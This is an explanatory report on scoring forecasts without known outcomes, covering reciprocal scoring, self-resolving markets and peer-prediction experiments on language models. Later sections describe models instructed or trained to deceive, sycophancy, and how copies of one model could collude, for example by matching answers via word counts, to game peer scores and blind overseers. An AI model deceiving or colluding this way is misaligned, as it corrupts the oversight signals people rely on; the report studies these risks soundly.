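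The reciprocal group was told that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. This may also have helped, because people tend to become more honest when they believe honesty will be rewarded, whatever the actual rule is. The study is fairly good evidence that people will work to match a panel they trust, but weak evidence about what two panels would do with only each other to match, especially on questions about 2100, which nobody can research by looking up last week's figures.

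### Ranking pandemic policies

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used two real panels, each with about a dozen forecasters who had done well in earlier tournaments. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total. Karger and colleagues told them to assume that the government imposed each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same, so they didn't have to treat a mask mandate as a sign of a severe epidemic. The exercise lasted two weeks. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days and could then talk to others on their own panel.

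The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. The top-ranked option combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The typical forecaster expected this combination to save about 48,000 lives, fewer than the total of about 65,000 expected from the three policies separately. A $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last and was expected to save no lives that year.

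This agreement doesn't show that the rankings were right. The forecasters drew on published models, medical papers and news stories, so the two teams probably read much of the same material. Comparisons with later research have a similar problem, according to Astral Codex Ten, because forecasters could match the leading study by finding it and repeating its results. Later studies did support the low rankings for contact tracing and for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. However, Karger and colleagues note that many actual American orders and recommendations were considerably looser than the policy in their question.

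The forecasts that could be checked were poor. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the official total was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the total had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance that the total would exceed 300,000. The prizes depended on the other team's forecasts, so nobody lost money for these mistakes.

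Nineteen forecasters completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, while seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Seven forecasters explained that their own team's median, even if wrong, was a good guide to the other team's. Lehmann treats this second study as a demonstration of how to use the method, because nobody can observe what the policies would have done.

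### Panels on human extinction

Karger and colleagues also suggested using reciprocal scoring for existential risks, such as a pandemic or war that wipes out humanity. These questions combine a long delay with selective resolution, since nobody can pay a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction. Reciprocal scoring avoids both problems by paying people soon after they forecast.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists gave their own probabilities and predicted what each group would say. On long-range questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring to reward those predictions. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 1%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

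Asking people separately for their own belief and their prediction of the group's lets them state an unpopular belief without losing the reward for predicting the group. But the reward covers only the prediction, so people have no direct incentive to work out their own belief or report it honestly. Without separate questions, the choice of panel would largely determine the answer. A forecaster who believed 3% and knew how the two groups thought would do best to report 6% when scored against the specialists and 1% against the superforecasters.

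### A market that settles itself

A forecaster has reason to hide evidence from a panel that knows too little to share its view. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by scoring each forecaster against someone who has seen that forecaster's report and a good deal more evidence. Their self-resolving prediction market works like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier report, combines them with its own evidence and reports a probability.
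2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last report before closing becomes the reference, in place of the outcome.
4. Each forecaster gets paid for improving on the previous report, as measured against the reference. The last few get a flat fee instead.

If the previous report was *a*, the forecaster reports *p* and the final report is *r*, the payment is

*r* · ln(*p*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*))

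This is the improvement in logarithmic score that the forecaster would expect if the event really had probability *r*. Srinivasan and colleagues call it a cross-entropy rule, after the standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Suppose the previous report was 0.5, the forecaster says 0.7 and the market ends at 0.8. The payment is

0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.17

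in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the market had ended at 0.4, the forecaster would have lost 0.17 nats.

The best report is the forecaster's expected value of *r*. If everyone is honest and starts from the same prior, this equals the forecaster's own belief. The last reporter will know everything the forecaster knows and more, so the final report is an unbiased proxy, just as a rational forecaster's own later forecast is.

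But a forecaster may be able to mislead later forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market that starts at 0.5, where one forecaster's evidence will justify a report of either 0.49 or 0.99, depending on what it shows. In this case it justifies 0.49, and the next forecaster has almost no evidence. If the market ends with the next forecaster's report, the first forecaster earns almost nothing for honestly reporting 0.49. If the first forecaster reports 0.99 instead, the next one also reports about 0.99, and the first earns 0.64 nats.

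This trick stops working when there is enough later evidence. Suppose an event is going to happen, the market starts at even odds, and 20 later forecasters each have an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Typically 16 signals are "yes" and four are "no". Each "yes" multiplies the odds by four and each "no" divides them by four, which leaves odds of 4¹², or about 17 million to one. A lie about one earlier signal changes those odds by a factor of 16, but the final report is still practically 1, so scoring against it is much like scoring against the outcome.

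Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later signals guarantee a given level of protection. If each signal is right 80% of the time, 21 signals are enough to keep any forecaster's expectation of the final report within one percentage point of its own belief, even if the forecaster lies. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the formula requires 149.

The last forecasters have too few forecasters after them to be scored, so the market pays them a flat fee to remove any reason to mislead. A flat fee also removes their reason to be careful, so the market closes at a random time and forecasters can't know in advance whether they will get the fee. For example, if the organiser wants an average of 50 scored forecasters and 21 on the flat fee, the market closes with probability 1/71 after each report, and each forecaster has a 26% chance of getting the flat fee.

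The proof that honesty is an equilibrium relies on strong assumptions. Forecasters must be rational, indifferent to risk and start from the same prior, and they must all know this about each other. Every signal must carry some minimum amount of information, and people must be able to work out a forecaster's signal from the report. The signals must also be independent given the outcome, meaning that once we know whether the event happens, we can learn nothing more about one forecaster's evidence from another's. Twenty forecasters who rely on the same mistaken article, or twenty copies of one language model, could violate this assumption. If each treated the others' reports as new evidence, the market's probability would move close to certainty in the wrong answer, and the market would pay the early reporters for moving it in that direction.

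### What keeps the market tied to the question

*Self-resolving*, an unsigned web page about prediction markets, objects that a market settled only by its participants can become disconnected from its question. It calls this "a Keynesian beauty contest", after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who win a prize by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. The page discusses simpler markets, but the objection applies here too. A trader who knows that the price is wrong can wait for the outcome and collect in an ordinary market, but in a self-resolving market makes money only if later participants come to agree.

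Srinivasan and colleagues concede that everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium. They argue that it pays nothing to anyone after the first reporter, because nobody improves on the previous report, while honest forecasters can expect to earn something. They also suggest filling the last places with trusted forecasters. This would give the people just before them a reason to be honest, which would give those one place earlier the same reason, and so on back to the start.

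The reply is only partly convincing. Forecasters still save effort by repeating an earlier number, and the first reporter can benefit when they do. If that reporter moves the market from 0.5 to 0.9 and everyone else repeats 0.9, the first reporter earns 0.37 nats whatever the truth is.

Paying forecasters sooner can make manipulation easier. Srinivasan and colleagues consider scoring each report against the one a fixed number of steps later. If that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 0.01 and 0.99, and each earns 4.5 nats for moving away from the previous report and matching the later one. Scoring every report against a single final reference removes this opportunity.

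There is little evidence on how people would behave in such a market. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij sees potential for self-resolving markets to be as accurate as ordinary ones and to handle long-term and counterfactual questions as well. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their design in experiments.

*Self-resolving* recommends at least a random chance of settling the market on outside data, and even a small chance could help a lot. Suppose everyone believes an event has a 0.9 chance, but the market is stuck at 0.5. If there is a 10% chance that the real outcome will settle the payments, the best report is

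0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

Once everyone reports 0.54, the best report rises to 0.576, and so on until it reaches 0.9. In the formal model of reciprocal scoring, forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake have the same effect. The organiser of a market on a counterfactual can't offer even a 1% chance of settling it on the real outcome, so the price reflects the question only if forecasters choose to be honest.

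## What happened when language models were graded and trained this way?

The proofs behind peer prediction and the truth serum apply to rational respondents who want high scores. A language model in training may not be like that, since training only makes it more likely to write whatever scored well. Several research groups have tried these scoring rules on models, mostly with factual questions. They kept the known answers out of the scoring and used them only to check the results.

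There is decent evidence that such scores can detect lies, mixed evidence that they improve a model's answers, and almost none that they elicit calibrated probabilities for events that never resolve. These are separate claims, because a model can honestly give a wrong answer, and it can correctly answer "true" without a sensible idea of how likely that answer is to be right.

### Letting a small model do the scoring

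Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Their method gives models three roles:

- The *source* answers a question and receives the score.
- The *target* answers the same question independently.
- The *expert*, often a much smaller model, predicts the target's answer.

The source's score is

log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

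where P is the probability that the expert assigns. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 before it reads the source's answer and 0.5 afterwards. The source earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats. If the source's answer misleads the expert, so that the probability falls to 0.1, the source loses 0.69 nats.

Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with answers from both models, which they call Alice and Bob. They then add the new question and Alice's answer to it, and calculate how likely the expert was to produce Bob's exact answer. They repeat the calculation without any of Alice's answers, and the score is the first result minus the second. The expert never has to judge whether an answer is true. If its probabilities are right, the average score is the mutual information between the two models' answers, so the method is a version of the many-question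 rules for free text.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. Real models don't share a prior, but a second theorem shows that honesty is still nearly the best strategy when there are enough participants and experts with priors drawn from the same population. Suppose there are four possible answers and the theorem's two limits on how much beliefs can vary add up to 1 nat. The formula then requires about 720 participants and 720 experts for 95% confidence that no participant can gain more than 0.1 nats by lying. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this guarantee can't explain its success.

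### Catching models that lie

To test whether the score detects lies, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to write false but extremely convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion.

The score separated honest answers from lies better when the expert was much smaller than the participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. For comparison, the small models also graded each answer from 1 to 10. These grades were worse than random guesses when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the small models, presumably because the lies were convincing.

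Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from a witness, so an honest witness and a liar make a similar difference to the juror's predictions. But honest testimony helps a lot when the juror can't solve the case and has to rely on the witness, and a lie then makes the predictions much worse. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that jurors can use testimony about a case they don't understand.

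Another test suggests that size isn't the only factor. The table shows how often the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on the same question. Guessing would give 50%.

| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Mistral-7B participants |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360M | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74% | 77% |
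| Mistral, 7B | 67% | 53% |

The small experts do well, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model does nearly as well, and the 3-billion-parameter one does worse than chance against Qwen2.5-7B. These results are good evidence that a small expert can be enough, but weaker evidence that smaller experts are generally better.

A model told to lie may also be easier to catch than one that has learned to mislead without being told to. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested MisleadLM, which became deceptive because another team trained it on human approval. They again found that weaker experts separated honest from deceptive answers better than stronger ones did. This result is more relevant to real training, but MisleadLM is built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is small by current standards.

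### A high score and a correct answer

Qiu and colleagues tested whether high scores also went to correct answers by comparing three Llama models' average scores with their accuracy in each of 85 subjects. The correlation was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but 0.33 in other subjects. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

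They suggest that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects, so these subjects would come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. If so, that is discouraging for long-range forecasting. Questions about politics or the economy in 2050 seem more like the humanities than like mathematics, because models may start from quite different priors and can't derive the answer.

Subject averages also don't show whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones within a subject, which matters more in training. The next table shows the correlation between an individual answer's score and whether the answer was correct. The bottom row shows the same correlation for grades given directly by a model of each size.

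| Scoring method | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest experts, correct answers tended to score slightly worse than incorrect ones. A developer with a good 7-billion-parameter judge would have gotten better results by having it grade the answers.

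Qiu and colleagues say that the correlations are low partly because correctness can take only two values. That does lower them, but far too little to explain these figures. If the scores followed a bell curve and the correct answers were exactly the top-scoring half, the correlation would still be 0.80. Having only two values also can't explain why the correlation turns negative.

### Retraining a deceptive model

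For the training test, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair it without using any correct answers.

Four copies of Llama answered each question, one of which had been told to deceive. A 135-million-parameter expert scored the answers, and the researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. Training on 120,000 of these pairs made the model more likely to write the high-scoring answer in each pair. This training restored most of the lost accuracy on questions held out of training, and worked better than training on pairs chosen by a 7-billion-parameter judge.

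The result is impressive for such a small expert, but the deceptive model may have recovered by imitating copies of itself that had no instruction to lie. If the score worked as intended, most of the preferred answers came from those three copies. Qiu and colleagues note that the same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo damage, but not that it can teach a model something new.

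*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements in ordinary models. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each judged whether proposed answers were correct, and earned rewards based on one another's verdicts. The method repeatedly raised the probability of verdicts that earned higher rewards, without retraining the models.

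The method pays a pair of judges by splitting a batch of questions in half. In each half, it multiplies the number of times both say "correct" by the number of times both say "incorrect", then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The payment is one half's result times the other's. Suppose each half has four questions, and the judges both say "correct" on two and "incorrect" on the other two. Each half gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the payment is 16. If one judge always says "correct", the payment is zero. If one judge instead swaps every verdict, each half gives −4 and the payment is still 16, so this rule doesn't distinguish honest verdicts from swapped ones either.

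The table compares the judges' majority vote after this process with the best alternative Chen and colleagues tried and with the best single judge before the process.

| Test | Best alternative | Best single judge | After the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
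| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The majority vote beat the best single judge on every test, but on all except GPQA, its lead over that judge was smaller than its lead over the best alternative. On MMLU, the two weaker judges rose from 42% and 46% to about 69%, so weak judges moving towards a stronger one may account for much of the improvement. Even the improved GPQA score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues say their method is limited to factual question answering.

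### A crowd of 64 answers from one model

The Bayesian truth serum needs answers from many respondents. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, instead used 64 responses sampled from a single model. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to change their answers to suit the user.

The training set had 800 true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths. Each question came with a user's opinion that put pressure on the model. In every response, the model answered the question and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward for reinforcement learning was the information score plus the prediction score, with equal weights.

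Suppose a user wrongly insists that a statement is false. Under this pressure, 24 of the 64 responses still say "true", which is 37.5%. The reward depends on what the responses predicted:

| Everyone's prediction for "true" | Information score for "true" | Information score for "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.58 | −0.26 |
| 50% | −0.42 | 0.32 |

If the predicted share of "true" answers is 25%, "true" is surprisingly common among the 64 answers and training favours it, but if the prediction is 50%, training on the same answers favours giving in to the user. The prediction score is supposed to prevent this by pushing predictions towards the actual share.

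After training, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under pressure on 4% of the test questions, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without pressure fell by 2 percentage points. These figures come from 100 test questions and one training run.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried other rewards on the same model. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

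| Reward | Change in answers that flip | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |

Training on the truth serum reduced flips about as much as training on the correct answers, even though the truth serum doesn't use them. The theory doesn't explain this well, because rewarding the prediction score alone achieved most of the improvement, and that score doesn't depend on the model's own true-or-false answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that telling the model in the prompt that surprisingly common answers would score higher may have helped. Responses in the majority may also have made better predictions, so that rewarding predictions indirectly rewarded the majority's answers.

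The robust version, which Witkowski and Parkes designed for small groups, has a stronger guarantee than the original but still made the model more sycophantic. Peer Truth Serum has a weaker guarantee but worked well. It asks for no predictions and rewards a response for matching a peer's, with a larger reward if the answer has been rare in the past. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the larger reward for rare answers reduces sycophancy, but acknowledge that the robust version may have failed because its scores are noisier.

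Results on other models were weaker. With the ordinary prompt, flips rose by 1 to 3 points on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Flips fell by 9 points on Phi-3, but the researchers had to choose that version of the model by hand, using the correct answers, because later versions gave the same answers with and without pressure. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their positions for longer, and the improvement was significant for three of them.

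The method also takes about 80 times as much computation as ordinary training on labelled examples, and one version of that ordinary training cut flips to 1%. The method therefore makes most sense where labels are scarce, as they are for unresolved questions.

### Why honest answers can stay wrong

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one in a large enough group, provided the predictions match how the group answers. They don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy. They also didn't measure whether the predictions matched, and they asked what percentage of *people* would say "true" but scored the prediction against 64 responses from a model.

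Another of their theorems shows that switching every response from honesty to some other rule for turning beliefs into answers can't raise the information score. But reversing every answer scores exactly as well as honesty. They argue that a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up reversing its answers, since it would have to pass through mixtures of honest and reversed answers, which score lower. This argument seems right for plain true-or-false questions.

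A mistake that every response shares is harder to correct. If all 64 responses answer "false" and predict that every response will, each one scores zero. No response scores above average, so training favours none of them, whether or not "false" is correct. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's false beliefs. This may be acceptable for reducing sycophancy, where the aim is to make the model's answers match its beliefs. But the reward would not correct a forecasting model that is confidently wrong about 2050.

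### The missing test on forecasts

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues come closest to testing these ideas on forecasts in *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026). They asked five open models yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training text ended. Each model answered each question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The researchers combined the votes in five ways, including majority voting, weighting by stated confidence, and choosing the surprisingly popular answer, and none of these methods did better than chance.

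On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Groups of models rarely seem to contain the well-informed minority that the rule relies on.

This result is discouraging, but it doesn't settle whether training models with a truth-serum reward could improve their forecasts, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues only combined the answers of existing models. If those models had no useful evidence about the events, no way of combining their answers could have helped.

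None of these four studies trained a model to give probabilities for future events, and their methods would need changes to do so. Mytsyk and colleagues reward the answer "true", which a model might give whether it thinks the probability is 0.6 or 0.95. Qiu and colleagues score whole written answers, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning, which makes up most of the text, while changing a forecast from 0.3 to 0.7 at the end would alter only one digit. A developer could score only the final number, but a mutual-information rule would still not reward calibration, because it treats probabilities as mere labels.

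A developer could test a modified version now using events that have already resolved. The developer would train one copy of a model on the peer score with outcomes hidden, and another on the Brier score with outcomes visible. Comparing both with the untrained model on later events would show whether the peer score had improved calibration or only made the model's explanations easier to predict.

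## Do copies of one model count as separate witnesses, and can they collude?

Mytsyk and colleagues treated 64 responses from one model as a crowd, and Qiu and colleagues trained with four copies of Llama. Both used rules designed for people who have separate evidence and report independently. Copies of one model share the same training text and parameters, so they may all make the same mistake. They may also collude, which means coordinating their reports in a way that raises their scores without making the reports more truthful. They can do this without communicating. Even without collusion, rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can strengthen its initial beliefs.

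### Agreement among copies is weak evidence

In the earlier example of an event with a 10% prior, three "yes" answers from forecasters who make independent mistakes imply an 88% chance. Copies of one model that read the same evidence in the same way provide only one signal, so their "yes" answers imply a 31% chance whether there are one, three or a thousand copies.

In practice, copies of one model give slightly different answers because each samples its own line of reasoning. Averaging many answers gives the developer a better estimate of what the model believes, but it doesn't show whether that belief is true.

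Using models from different companies may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors (forecast minus outcome) was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If *n* forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + *r*(*n* − 1)) independent forecasters. At 0.77, three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters and a thousand as 1.3.

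But the correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are, because their errors are calculated from the same outcomes. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters pick unrelated random numbers around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes add 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors and the forecasts add 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from an earlier study instead of measuring it on the same questions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

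*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the shared outcome by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer on 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than if they guessed at random. Still, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

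Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to share mistakes, even after accounting for which company made each model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families judge other models' written answers, and all nine favoured models that made mistakes like their own. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

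The shared errors may come from people. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community overestimated probabilities on technology questions by an average of 25 percentage points, and Spiro's three models overestimated them by the same amount. Across five subjects, human and model biases correlated at 0.87. Five subjects are too few to be sure that the errors come from people, but if models learned their biases from human writing, another company's model trained on much the same writing will probably have them too.

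### When copies change strategy together

Under peer prediction, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, so no forecaster gains by being the only one to lie. But a training update changes every copy of a model at once, so the developer also has to check whether all the copies would score higher by lying together.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) formalizes this idea. Each player assumes that if it changes strategy, another player will make the same change with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, the stable strategies are the ordinary Nash equilibria. When *b* is 1, as it is for exact copies, a strategy is stable only if no other strategy would score higher when everyone used it. In the peer-prediction example, honesty is stable when *b* is 0 but not when *b* is 1, because forecasters score −0.187 on average when everyone is honest and −0.047 when everyone always says "no".

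Rules that reward mutual information give zero to copies that always say "no", but copies can beat these rules with the earlier trick of saying "yes" whenever a question has an even number of words. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with an even prior, honest copies match 68% of the time and earn 0.096 bits per question. If half the questions have an even number of words, copies that count words always match. They both say "yes" 500 times and both say "no" 500 times, while chance would produce 250 of each, so every answer earns log₂(500/250) = 1 bit.

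The table shows what one copy earns per question, depending on what its peer does.

| | Peer is honest | Peer counts words |
|---|---|---|
| Copy is honest | 0.096 bits | 0 |
| Copy counts words | 0 | 1 bit |

If only one copy switches to counting words, it loses its 0.096 bits, so honesty is an equilibrium. If all the copies switch together, they earn about ten times as much as before, and the scorer learns nothing about the events from their answers.

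Small training steps may not lead to this strategy. If each copy counts words on an independently chosen tenth of the questions, two copies match 65% of the time instead of 68%, and the reward falls to 0.067 bits. Training would therefore discourage counting words unless the copies already did it on more than about 26% of questions. A model is unlikely to start out doing it that often, but earlier training may have given it other strong habits, such as saying "no" to anything that sounds dramatic.

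### Which scoring rules this defeats

Word counting also defeats rules that use the reports themselves to estimate how often forecasters would agree by chance. Such a rule subtracts the match rate on different questions from the match rate on the same question, so word counters score 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points, while honest copies score 18. The payment in the peer elicitation games described earlier has the same weakness, because it also rewards answers that vary across questions but match on the same question.

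The original peer-prediction rule resists word counting because the scorer fixes the prior and the implied predictions in advance. In the 10% example, copies that count words would average −0.213, worse than the −0.187 they would average by answering honestly. The copies would still score best by saying "no" every time.

Qiu and colleagues use a separate expert model to predict each answer, so the predictions used for scoring don't have to come from the participants' reports. How much this helps depends on the expert's information. Suppose the expert has no evidence of its own and its predictions assume honest answers. It initially gives each copy a 50% chance of saying "yes". Given one copy's answer, it gives the other a 68% chance of matching. Every match then earns log₂(0.68/0.50) = 0.444 bits, whatever caused it.

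| How the scorer forms its expectations | Honest | Count words | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the copies' own reports | 0.096 | 1 | 0 |
| From a fixed expert that expects honesty | 0.096 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| From an expert that reads the question and knows the copies' habit | 0.096 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed expert more than halves the reward for word counting, but it also rewards copies that always say "yes". An expert that accounts for the copies' habit removes both rewards, because it can predict each answer from the question alone and the other copy's answer adds no information. This protection fails if the copies have information that the expert lacks. If a hidden line in their instructions determines their answers, the expert can predict that the answers will match but not what they will be, and the reward goes back up to one bit. A false belief that the copies share and the expert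 lacks raises the reward in the same way.

Qiu and colleagues include a score that could train the expert to predict better, and so perhaps to recognise new habits, but they didn't use it in their experiments. They do show the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, which might help it spot a habit. If the two models' answers matched every time, though, the examples could also teach the expert to expect matches and reward them more.

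### Copies in coordination games

Experiments suggest that copies of one model are very good at choosing the same answer without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to give a valid answer to an open question, such as naming a city. Some had to give the same answer as another player of the same kind, while others had to give a different one.

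| Goal | Copies of a model gave the same answer | People gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match the other player | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 3.5% |

Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. Telling a model that it was playing an identical copy, rather than "another person", changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results. Much of the matching therefore probably comes from shared habits rather than from reasoning about a copy.

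In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 models play copies of itself once, without communicating, and told the players that they were all running the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, and 0 meant the worst equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. Across seven types of two-player game, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna almost always scored above zero, and Gemini reached 1 in five of them. In games with several equilibria, a positive score may only mean that the copies found a better equilibrium than the worst one.

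Copies did much worse when they had to choose different actions. Three Gemma models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 on those games, where −1 is the worst possible result. Most models also did badly in games with four to six copies on two teams. Nearly all of them fell below the equilibrium score on nearly every type of game when they had three actions to choose from. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the team games because of the cost, so we don't know whether stronger models would fail too.

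Some models cooperate when told that the other player is similar to them, even though each would do better by defecting alone. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Almost all the models defected when told nothing about similarity. When told that the other player was 100% similar, six of the nine cooperated every time. GPT-5.4 mini never did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

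More reasoning doesn't necessarily help copies choose the same answer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions with several equally good answers. The models often matched as well as people did, but failed where the obvious choice depended on culture or a feel for numbers. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list.

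None of these groups scored models by peer prediction or trained them on the results. The experiments show that copies can match on a single question, and peer scores reward matching, so the copies' failures to choose different actions are little reassurance that they can't collude. But scoring a full bit requires answers that match *and* vary across many questions for some reason unrelated to the evidence, and no model in these experiments had to invent such a scheme.

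### How majority-vote training strengthens the first answer

A model's answers can drift away from the truth in training without any collusion. In majority-vote training, the developer samples several answers to a question from one model, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the samples that match it. Researchers use this method on mathematics problems when they have no answer key.

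Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the effect for yes-or-no questions with three samples. Let *p* be the chance that the model says "yes". A "yes" sample wins the vote unless both of the others say "no", so it earns a reward with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². A "no" sample earns one with probability 1 − *p*². The difference between these is 2*p* − 1, and the average push towards "yes" is

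*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

This is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so training strengthens whichever answer the model already favours.

If the developer rewarded answers for matching real outcomes, and the event had a true chance of *q*, the same calculation would give *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1). Majority voting therefore replaces the true chance, *q*, with the model's own opinion, *p*. The two rewards push the model in the same direction only when it already favours the more likely answer.

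Even then, the result is a poor forecast. Suppose a model says "yes" 60% of the time to a question whose true chance is 0.6. Training pushes it to say "yes" every time. If the developer reads the share of "yes" answers as a probability, the forecast rises from 0.6 to 1, and its expected Brier score falls from −0.24 to −0.40. Right-or-wrong rewards based on real outcomes would have the same effect, because they don't reward calibration either.

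*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained this way ends up always giving its initial majority answer, if that answer remains the majority answer and each update makes it more common. In the paper's analysis, a full round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If that factor were 2, an answer that started at 60% would rise to 75%, 86% and 92% over three rounds, whether or not it was right.

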